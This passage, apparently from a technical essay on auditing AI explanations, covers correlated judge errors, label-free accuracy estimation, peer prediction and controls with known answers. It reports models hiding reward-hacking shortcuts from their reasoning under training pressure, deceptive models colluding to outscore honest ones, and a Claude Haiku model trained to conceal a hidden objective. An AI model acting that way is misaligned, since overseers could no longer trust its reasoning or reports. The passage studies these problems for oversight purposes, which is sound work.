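None of the three studies tested judges on explanations. The judges graded exam answers, pairs of sentences, essays and replies, all of which people can label directly. Shared errors could be more common with explanations, because a judge that cannot inspect the target model must rely mostly on plausibility, and language models learn what sounds plausible from much the same text. The figure of 2.18 effective votes may not hold for a panel that grades explanations, but it is a good reason not to assume that nine judges would provide nine effective votes.

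### A faulty score behind both models

Even very different models will make the same mistakes if they learn from the same faulty score. Suppose a bank tests explanations of its loan approvals by setting the feature each explanation names to zero and checking whether the approval score falls. If an applicant has no debt, that feature is already zero, so the explanation "no debt" always fails the test, even when it was the main reason for the approval.

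An explainer trained to pass this test will learn never to give "no debt" as a reason, and an auditor trained on the test's verdicts will learn to reject that reason. If having no debt decided 150 of 1,000 approvals, the explainer will give some other reason for all 150, and the auditor will accept any that pass the test. The bank will see the two models agree perfectly and may conclude that the explanations are correct. Buying the auditor from another company will not help, because the error comes from the verdicts it is trained on.

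The natural language autoencoder is an extreme case because its explainer and auditor learn from the same reconstruction error. This shared training signal could produce the private codes in Dingeto's experiments.

It can be hard to find out whether two models share a source of labels. The Decider's developers used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of its training data, and one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors was GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same series. Rao and Callison-Burch name this as one possible route to shared errors, but the number of labels that came from GPT-5.6 Sol is not in the published records. Jev's developers have not disclosed its training data.

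A bank that controls its own training can at least use different tests for the two models. It could train the explainer with zero as the replacement value and the auditor with the average applicant's values. The second test has its own faults, but it can detect "no debt" as a reason, so the two models will disagree about the 150 approvals and the bank can investigate why.

### Training an explainer against its auditor

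An auditor that starts out independent may not remain so if its verdicts become the explainer's reward. Suppose it catches 90% of explanations that cite a feature the classifier does not use, but only 20% of those that cite one it does use and exaggerate its importance. At first, the explainer produces 90 false explanations of the first type and 10 of the second, and the auditor catches 81 + 2 = 83. Training makes the explainer less likely to repeat whatever the auditor rejects. If it ends up producing 10 of the first type and 90 of the second, the auditor will catch only 9 + 18 = 27. The rejection rate will have fallen by about two thirds, which looks like progress, but the explainer will still be producing 100 false explanations, and most of them will now be of the type the auditor usually misses.

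Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

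*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 888 to about 801, and the number left out rose from 112 to about 459. An auditor that relied on the reasoning would have reported a decrease in shortcuts when they had increased.

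Google later stopped the training process from seeing the reasoning, and in a comparable run after that change, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

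Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut received a lower reward than reasoning that took the same shortcut without mentioning it, so training made unmentioned shortcuts more common, even if the model had no intent to hide them.

A natural precaution is to train the explainer against one auditor and test it with another. How well this works depends on how far the two auditors share errors. Suppose each misses 20% of false explanations, and training removes exactly the ones that the first auditor catches. All the remaining false explanations are then ones it misses. If the auditors' misses are independent, the second will still miss only 20% of them. If their misses have correlation φ, it will miss

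0.2 + φ × (1 − 0.2)

With the 0.391 that Kohli measured for a different task, this comes to 51%. The second auditor would still be useful, but it would catch about half of the remaining false explanations instead of four fifths.

### Access to the target and independence from it

An auditor as unlike the target as possible, which these findings seem to favour, gives up the ability to read the target's activations. It has to work from the explanation and the target's visible behaviour, so it may miss what an investigator most wants to know, such as a secret the target never writes down. Activation oracles can make sense of a model's activations because they start as copies of that model. Closely related models also tend to predict a target's behaviour better than unrelated ones, though not necessarily because they have any insight into its reasons.

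The more accurate of two auditors is not always the better choice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are false. A closely related auditor accepts 80 of them and rejects 20 true ones, so it is right 90% of the time. A more distant auditor accepts only 50 false explanations but rejects 100 true ones, so it is right 85% of the time. The distant auditor is the better choice if false refusal notices do a lot of harm, but not if the bank is unable to review the 100 true explanations it rejects.

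An auditor less closely related to the model it checks may work just as well when all the evidence is in the text. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had an OpenAI model write course reviews that were supposed to express particular opinions, such as approval of the lecturer, and used another OpenAI model to check whether they did. Because the two models might share mistakes, the researchers tested this auditor and one from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on real student reviews that people had labelled. They left some of the labels unchanged, and in others they reversed an opinion or added one that the review did not contain.

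They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The Google auditor scored 0.62 and the OpenAI auditor 0.56. The Google auditor also scored higher on each of the two collections of reviews, with 0.58 to 0.51 on one and 0.67 to 0.62 on the other.

The independent auditor therefore did at least as well as the one from the same family, but this is limited evidence for choosing an independent auditor. People wrote these reviews, so the test could not show whether the OpenAI auditor tends to miss the mistakes of OpenAI's writing model. Google's model may also just be better at the task. In addition, the auditors were checking labels on reviews rather than explanations of a model, and access to a model's activations would not have helped them.

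A model trained on another model's labels, as a bank's auditor might be trained on a language model's verdicts, seems to gain more when the two models are less similar. The labels are then more likely to contain information that the model being trained lacks. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model gained more from a weaker one's labels when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

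Investigators can also divide the work between models. A model closely related to the target can read its activations and propose a claim, such as that the target is hiding the word "leaf". A different model can then design experiments to test the claim, which is accepted only if the target's behaviour in them supports it. The related model may still fail to propose the right claim, as the oracles trained on word-hiding models did, but a false claim no longer passes just because that model and the target have similar beliefs.

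The secret-word experiment also suggests that an auditor can sometimes have both access and independence. The most successful oracle was closely related to every model it read but had not been trained on any of their activations. If a developer suspects that a late stage of training gave a model a hidden goal, an oracle trained on the version saved before that stage may be the best auditor available. This will not work for a fault that dates from the model's original training, because the earlier versions have it too. The developer then needs an auditor with a different origin, and Kohli's correlations show that choosing a model from another company does not guarantee one.

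## Estimating an auditor's accuracy without labels

A bank that cannot guarantee that its auditors are independent would still want to know how often each one is wrong. It has no list of correct verdicts, but it can count how often the auditors agree. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an early method by Dawid and Skene (1979), who, without knowing the correct diagnoses, estimated the accuracy of doctors who had reviewed medical charts. Their algorithm estimates the diagnoses from the doctors' opinions and uses them to estimate each doctor's accuracy. It then estimates the diagnoses again, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing much.

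### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose each auditor gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an explanation is faithful. Assume that the auditors' errors are independent and that each auditor is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful explanations. Two auditors with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = ½(1 + c₁c₂)

Here c is twice an auditor's accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for an auditor that guesses at random and 1 for one that is always right.

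With two auditors, the bank has one equation and two unknowns. Agreement of 74% could mean accuracies of 90% and 80%, or of about 85% each. A third auditor adds two more pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Suppose auditors A and B agree on 74% of explanations, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then

c_A × c_B = 0.48

c_A × c_C = 0.32

c_B × c_C = 0.24

Combining these gives c_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c_A is 0.8. Then c_B is 0.6 and c_C is 0.4, so the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

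The equations also allow c_A to be −0.8, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreement between auditors unchanged. To rule this out, the bank has to assume that its auditors do better than chance. This is usually reasonable but not always safe. For example, the metric that deletes steps from a model's reasoning preferred the unfaithful reasoning about two times in three.

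Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) derived this solution in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues object that it is wrong in general, because auditors can be more accurate on one class than on the other. Suppose half of the explanations are faithful, and three auditors each accept all the faithful ones but reject only 60% of the unfaithful ones. Each auditor is right 80% of the time, but all the errors are on unfaithful explanations, so the auditors make the same errors more often than the formula allows for. Each pair agrees on 76% of explanations, and the formula gives an accuracy of 86% for every auditor. Real auditors may well have this bias, since a language model that judges by plausibility will accept too many explanations.

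Other methods can handle unequal accuracy by using more of the data. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues calculate the accuracies from how often each of the eight possible combinations of three auditors' verdicts occurs. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses how verdicts vary together in pairs and triples. Both methods still require the auditors' errors to be independent within each class.

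### When the auditors are wrong together

Now suppose that a tenth of the bank's explanations are of a kind that fools all three auditors, while on the other nine tenths they behave as before. The auditors always agree on the extra tenth, so their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. The same equations now give these results:

| Auditor | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
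| A | 90% | 81% |
| B | 83% | 72% |
| C | 74% | 63% |

All three auditors have become less accurate, but the estimates have stayed the same or risen. The auditors would have given the same verdicts if they had been right about the extra tenth, and their accuracies would then have been 91%, 82% and 73%. So no method that uses only the verdicts, however many there are, can distinguish these two situations.

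Platanios and colleagues found that their own classifiers shared errors. The classifiers came from NELL, a system that learns facts from the web, and decided, for instance, whether "Monongahela" is the name of a river. One used the spelling of the name, while others used adjectives, verbs or phrases that appear near it. NELL's developers had tried to make the errors independent, but pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict. With three classifiers, the formula's estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some estimated error rates were outside the possible range.

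Platanios and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption of independence and treated the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as an unknown. With four classifiers, this gives 11 equations for 15 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. They chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the observed agreement allows. This reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories tested. On a harder task, matching brain scans to the passages of a novel that people were reading, the estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 points with four.

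This method would not help the bank. It would produce accuracies of 90%, 83% and 74% with fully independent errors, because those values fit the observed agreement perfectly. The NELL classifiers also had two advantages over a panel of language models. They used different evidence from one another, and in several categories none had an error rate above 10%, so even shared errors were rare. The nine judges in Kohli's panel all received the same text and were wrong much more often, and together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

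### What disagreement can prove

A more cautious approach is to assume nothing about the errors and use the verdicts only to rule out impossible levels of accuracy. Suppose two auditors disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so together they made at least 30 errors, and at least one of them made 15 or more. If the bank requires every auditor to be at least 90% accurate, at least one has failed. If the two agree on all 100 cases, the bank can't rule out any level of accuracy for either auditor, because both could be right every time or wrong every time.

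Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each type of case, and a program tries every possible count of cases of each type. The alarm goes off if no set of counts would let all the auditors meet the minimums. It produces no false alarms as long as the cases have correct answers, even if the auditors' errors are correlated, because the program considers every pattern of errors.

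The alarm can work without comparing the auditors case by case. In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, language models audited another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems, and each auditor had to be right on more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers wrong, so it could have met this requirement only if at most 53 answers were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers correct, so it could have met the requirement only if at most 93 were correct. If both had met it, there could have been at most 146 answers in total, but there were 281, so at least one of the two auditors must have failed.

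The true answers show that both models had failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones. The alarm could not have revealed this because it shows only that at least one model has failed, not which one or why.

Auditors can be inaccurate even when the alarm does not go off. In the bank's example with the extra tenth, auditors B and C disagree on 34.2% of explanations, so at least one of them is wrong at least 17.1% of the time. Their actual error rates are much higher, at 28% and 37%. The bound does not count errors that both auditors make on the same explanation.

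*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) also applies the alarm to verdicts with three options. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. One grader gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other, GPT-4, gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. The paper reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%, but the counts do not support this. If the correct verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of the cases of each type. The general method is sound, but these two graders did not disagree enough to set off the alarm at a required accuracy of 50%.

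The requirement that cases have correct answers is also harder to meet for explanations than for arithmetic. If one of the bank's auditors tests for sufficiency and another for necessity, they can disagree even though each is right by its own definition of "faithful". The alarm may then go off only because the bank never chose a definition.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

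The methods so far take the verdicts as given. Peer prediction instead tries to give participants a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Researchers first developed it for collecting judgments from people, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. It works like this:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
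2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability that participant B would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads participant A's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. Participant A's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The procedure repeats for the other pairs of participants, and each participant receives its average score.

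If A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 0.02 to 0.08, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.01, A scores −0.69. A vague answer that leaves the probability at 0.02 scores zero, so the method rewards informative answers as well as honest ones. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help others predict even the mistakes less informed people will make.

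Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about these scores. The first applies when all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. In that case, no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher expected score than they get when everyone is honest.

The second theorem allows beliefs to differ within a limit, provided that they come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be almost the best policy. Suppose there are four possible answers, the theorem's two measures of variation in beliefs add up to 2, and the bank wants 95% confidence that a participant could gain no more than 0.1 by being dishonest. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main experiments used four participants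 and one expert, so this guarantee does not explain their success.

Those experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size. Retraining with an ordinary judge's ratings worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge. In tests of whether scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones, ordinary judges did worse than chance when judging models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

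Weaker experts often did better. In one comparison, the scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can predict most answers by itself, so its predictions change little whether a participant is honest or dishonest. The correlation between average scores and accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so in practice the method needs some labels.

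The main theorems do not cover collusion because they consider what one participant can gain by changing its answers while the others stay honest. If several participants change together, their false answers can help to predict one another. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. With a smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

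This matters even if the participants don't conspire. In the theorems, an answer is honest if it reports what the participant believes, and several models can believe the same false thing. The bank's explainers might all cite income or debt, whichever sounds more plausible for each applicant, and their explanations would then predict one another well. An explainer that correctly named the empty address line would probably do little to help a weak expert predict the others' explanations, so it could receive the lowest score. Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions whose true answers several models can often work out. It is less clear that the method would favour the truth about how one particular classifier works internally.

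### How many labels a judge can save

Perhaps the bank can afford a few reliable verdicts, for instance by running a long series of experiments on its classifier for each of 500 explanations. It could then use them to correct a cheap judge that grades all the others. A method called prediction-powered inference does this by adding the judge's average error on the labelled cases to its average verdict on the unlabelled ones:

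estimate = average verdict on unlabelled cases + average of (label − verdict) on labelled cases

Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 100,000 unlabelled explanations. Of the 500 labelled ones, it accepts 83%, but 91% are faithful. The bank adds the difference of 8 percentage points to the 82% and estimates that 90% of its explanations are faithful.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much such a judge can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can make each label worth at most

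1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, and the formula gives at most 2. A judge that is no better than the model it evaluates can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed. This holds for every unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels and yes-or-no verdicts and does not model how the verdicts depend on the particular question.

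The bank's example shows why. Suppose 90% of its explanations are faithful and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 explanations, it correctly rejects 90 of the 100 unfaithful ones but also rejects 90 of the 900 faithful ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39, and 500 labels with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 820 labels without it.

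In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but not beyond a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

Skipping the correction is unsafe even when the judge is highly accurate. A judge that is right 90% of the time can overstate one model's score by up to 10 points and understate another's by as much. It can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions about which features a classifier uses and gets 80 right. One explainer gets the same 80 right and five more, and another gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge grades them against its own answers, the explainer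 with 85 correct answers scores 95 and the one with 95 correct answers scores 85.

The limit applies only when the evaluated model is at least as good as its judge. A judge may be better than the model if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a version of prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model can reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of four. An auditor with good access to the target's internals might be accurate enough to benefit.

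Another way to correct a judge is to work backwards from its error rates. If it accepts a share t of faithful explanations and a share f of unfaithful ones, then

share of faithful explanations = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

With 82% accepted, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this again gives 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates and can let them vary by kind of output. But someone must know the rates or at least set limits on them. If the bank wrongly believed that its judge accepted every faithful explanation, the same calculation would give 80%.

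All these corrections estimate averages and do not show which individual notices are false. They also carry over any systematic error in the bank's 500 labels.

### Checking explanations from outside

The bank can experiment on its own classifier, but a consumer group that distrusts the bank may have only the personal details, decisions and explanations that applicants can share. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases such an outsider would need for an audit.

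They study local explanations, which describe how a classifier behaves near one input. Each consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the classifier's decisions there. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it rejects people who earn between £20,000 and £25,000 and owe between £10,000 and £15,000. The outsider can test this by checking whether the bank also rejected other applicants in that region. An explanation is bad if its rule differs from the bank's decision for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The outsider wants to estimate what share of the bank's explanations are bad.

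The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region, and let ε be the larger of the two margins of error that the outsider allows. Under mild conditions on the data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, whatever method the outsider uses, there are a classifier and an explainer that will defeat it at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

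c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so regions a tenth as large require about ten times as many cases. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. It splits the cases into two groups and uses the decisions in one group to test the explanations in the other. The size of the regions is therefore what mainly determines whether an audit is feasible.

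The share of applicants in a region falls quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature is spread evenly over its range, the features are independent, and a region covers a tenth of each range. With two features, the region contains one applicant in 100. With ten, it contains one in ten billion, so the bank would probably never have a second applicant in the same region.

The bank could use larger regions, but a simple rule may not hold over a large one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation applies a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. That fraction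 is less than one in a billion with 20 dimensions, and an ordinary photograph has many thousands of dimensions.

The lower bound is for the worst case, and some classifiers and explainers will be easier to audit. But an outsider who suspects that the bank is making up its explanations cannot assume an easy case. The result does not cover SHAP, whose explanations do not specify a region or a rule. Even a successful audit would be only a minimum check, because a rule can match every decision in its region and still be misleading about the reasons for those decisions.

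Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can never verify them when the data have many dimensions. They argue for a third-party auditor with much more access, perhaps including the model's parameters or its training data. An auditor that could run the bank's classifier could create a few hundred applicants in the same region as a real one, instead of waiting for a second to apply, but it would have to make sure they were realistic.

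## Testing auditors on cases with a known answer

Nobody can check an auditor's verdicts on ordinary explanations, but a bank that can retrain its classifier can produce explanations it knows are false. For example, it could train a new classifier on debt alone and give the auditor 100 explanations of its decisions that cite income. The classifier never received anyone's income, so the auditor is wrong each time it accepts one. Such a test case, called a control, needs no human labels because the bank knows the right verdict from how it built the case. The empty explanation that revealed only class names was also a control.

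### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose readings seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 apparent effects even when no real effect exists.

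*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews similar results in AI. Attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on activations have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own example, the language model BERT, with random weights, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

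Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but multiple testing doesn't explain the probe's success. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words in its input, so a probe can learn to associate the activations produced by "superb" with favourable reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative. An evaluator applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all the copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Suppose a probe is right 88% of the time on the trained network and up to 79% of the time on the copies. The finding then rests on the trained network's nine-point lead over the best copy, rather than its 38-point lead over guessing. When the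 paper applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. Evaluators can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

These controls work well for claims about what a network has learned, such as that a unit detects legal language, but less well for attributions. A loan classifier with random weights may happen to give more weight to income than to debt, so an attribution that puts income first could be correct. But an attribution should at least change when the weights do, and some heat-maps for images still look plausible after researchers randomise the weights.

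The paper calls this sort of correction "a low bar", because two incompatible explanations can both do better on the trained network than on any random one. Large networks often contain redundant pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. If the evidence does not distinguish between the explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

### Changes that should and should not matter

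Researchers can also test a metric with controls. MetaQuantus, a program by Hedström and colleagues, changes a classifier or its input, then recalculates the explanation and its score. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. A good metric's score should stay about the same after a minor change but shift after a disruptive one. For images, a minor change might add noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one noise of up to 1. To change the classifier, the program multiplies every weight by a random number that averages 1, with a spread of 0.001 for a minor change and 2 for a disruptive one.

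MetaQuantus calculates two quantities for each kind of change:

IAC = (1/K) × Σ d(q, q′ₖ)

IEC = (1/(N × L)) × Σ U

IAC, or intra-consistency, compares a metric's scores before and after the change. Here q is the list of original scores for N inputs, q′ₖ is the list after the kth of K random changes, and d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which is high when the scores have not shifted systematically up or down. IEC, or inter-consistency, covers L different explainers. After a minor change, U is 1 if an explainer keeps its place in the ranking and 0 otherwise. After a disruptive change, U is 1 if the explanation's score gets worse. The overall score averages four figures:

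MC = (IAC_minor + (1 − IAC_disruptive) + IEC_minor + IEC_disruptive) / 4

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet photographs, and overall scores ranged from 0.480 to 0.698, where 1 is perfect. The table shows scores for three of the metrics, averaged over changes to the image and to the classifier. Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads its attributions.

| Metric | Overall score | Explainers that keep their rank after a minor change | Explanations that score worse after a disruptive change |
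|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 | 71% | 72% |
| Complexity | 0.562 | 100% | 17% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 34% | 51% |

After noise too faint to change the prediction, Faithfulness Correlation ranked the three explainers in the experiment about as consistently as a random shuffle, which would leave each explainer in its place one time in three. Complexity, by contrast, ranks explainers the same way every time but seldom detects that the classifier has broken down.

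No metric came close to 1, but this is less alarming. If a minor change shifts a metric's scores at random, without raising or lowering them overall, its p-values will average about 0.5, as they did for most of the metrics. Such a metric can score at most 0.875 overall. This part of the test therefore does not penalise random instability, and Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping both scored about 0.51 on it.

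A metric could also do very well without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric that ignored the explanation and returned the classifier's confidence in its original prediction would barely change after a minor alteration and would drop after a disruptive one. Pixel-Flipping, which averages the classifier's outputs, may have done well partly for this reason. MetaQuantus is useful for eliminating bad metrics, but its controls do not include any explanation known to be right.

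### Models made abnormal on purpose

Researchers can create a case with a known answer by building a peculiarity into a model. An early test of this kind, *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), compared deliberately abnormal image classifiers with a reference set of normal ones. If explanations reflect how a model behaves, an abnormal model's explanations should differ from those of the normal models.

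The explanations revealed stark differences, such as a classifier that relied on shape much more than usual, but were less effective at revealing subtler ones, such as a classifier trained on incomplete data. They also generally failed to identify the inputs that caused abnormal behaviour, such as pictures containing a backdoor trigger, a small pattern that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. This failure is serious because someone who suspects a backdoor most needs to know which inputs set it off. The methods are several years old, but the gap between stark and subtle faults is a reason to be cautious about later tests that plant only one large fault.

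### Computing the right answer

For some systems, a program can compute the correct answer exactly. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) do this for language models that explain a decision policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state of an environment. Model checking goes through every state a system can reach and computes the exact probability of each outcome. For every state s and action a, the checker computes Q(s, a), the probability of eventually reaching the goal after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

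Suppose a robot on a slippery floor can move right or down. Moving right reaches the exit with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot on a square from which its best chance of reaching the exit is 0.5, so Q for moving right is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If Q for moving down is 0.6, moving right is better, and an explanation that depends on down being better must be false.

Gross and Spieker ask short questions about facts that could make up an explanation, rather than grading whole explanations. The questions cover such things as which action is best, how likely success is, and whether a group of states contains a dead end. They used seven environments, including two classic puzzles, a delivery task and a stock-trading task, and chose up to 20 questions of each type, favouring those that were difficult according to the checker's results. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the small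 Gemma 3 1B 0.43, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

The detailed scores do not support their conclusion that the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, does worse than guessing because it commits to wrong answers. In four of the seven environments, every score for "which state is more promising?" and "which state is safer?" is exactly 0 or 1, even for random guessing, so each of these scores probably comes from a single question. Without them, Gemma 3 1B averages about 0.50 and random guessing about 0.47. The two larger models still score well above both.

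Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and 0.98 on measuring water with jugs. It scored only 0.59 on scheduling jobs, close to the 0.53 for guessing. The river and jug puzzles are famous, so the model may have memorized their solutions.

The main limitation is that the questions concern optimal behaviour, not what a particular policy does or why. Gross and Spieker argue that a model must be able to answer them before it can faithfully explain any policy. This seems too strong. A policy may move down because of a bad habit from training, and an explainer could report that habit correctly without knowing that moving right was better. For the bank, the equivalent would be testing whether an explainer knows which applicants will repay their loans, when the question is why the classifier rejected one of them.

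*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) computes the right answer for the policy itself. It asks for a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. Under the bank's rule, an applicant with a low income and a listed postcode has two such reasons, "low income" and "listed postcode". When there are few enough possible inputs to enumerate, a program can find every minimal sufficient reason and accept any of them, so it isn't a problem that a decision can have more than one correct explanation.

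The explainers saw an input and the policy's decision but not the policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact answer in 58% of 120 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 50% and Gemini Flash-Lite in 16%. With so few cases, the difference between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also use this kind of exact answer to predict what a faulty auditor would do in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses policies that allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and its level of authorisation. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute an exact grade for any explanation. The researchers deliberately damage one stage of the grading and measure the size and direction of the resulting errors. They then train a model on the damaged grades while also recording the exact ones. The paper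 argues that the errors measured beforehand predict how the training will go wrong.

Enumerating every input soon becomes impossible as inputs grow. An application form with ten features, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, and a paragraph of text has far more.

### A model trained to hide an objective

Large language models are beyond the reach of exact computation, but researchers can plant something in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model grades another model's answers during training.)

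The audited model's training began with documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use other tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just find individual biases such as adding chocolate to recipes.

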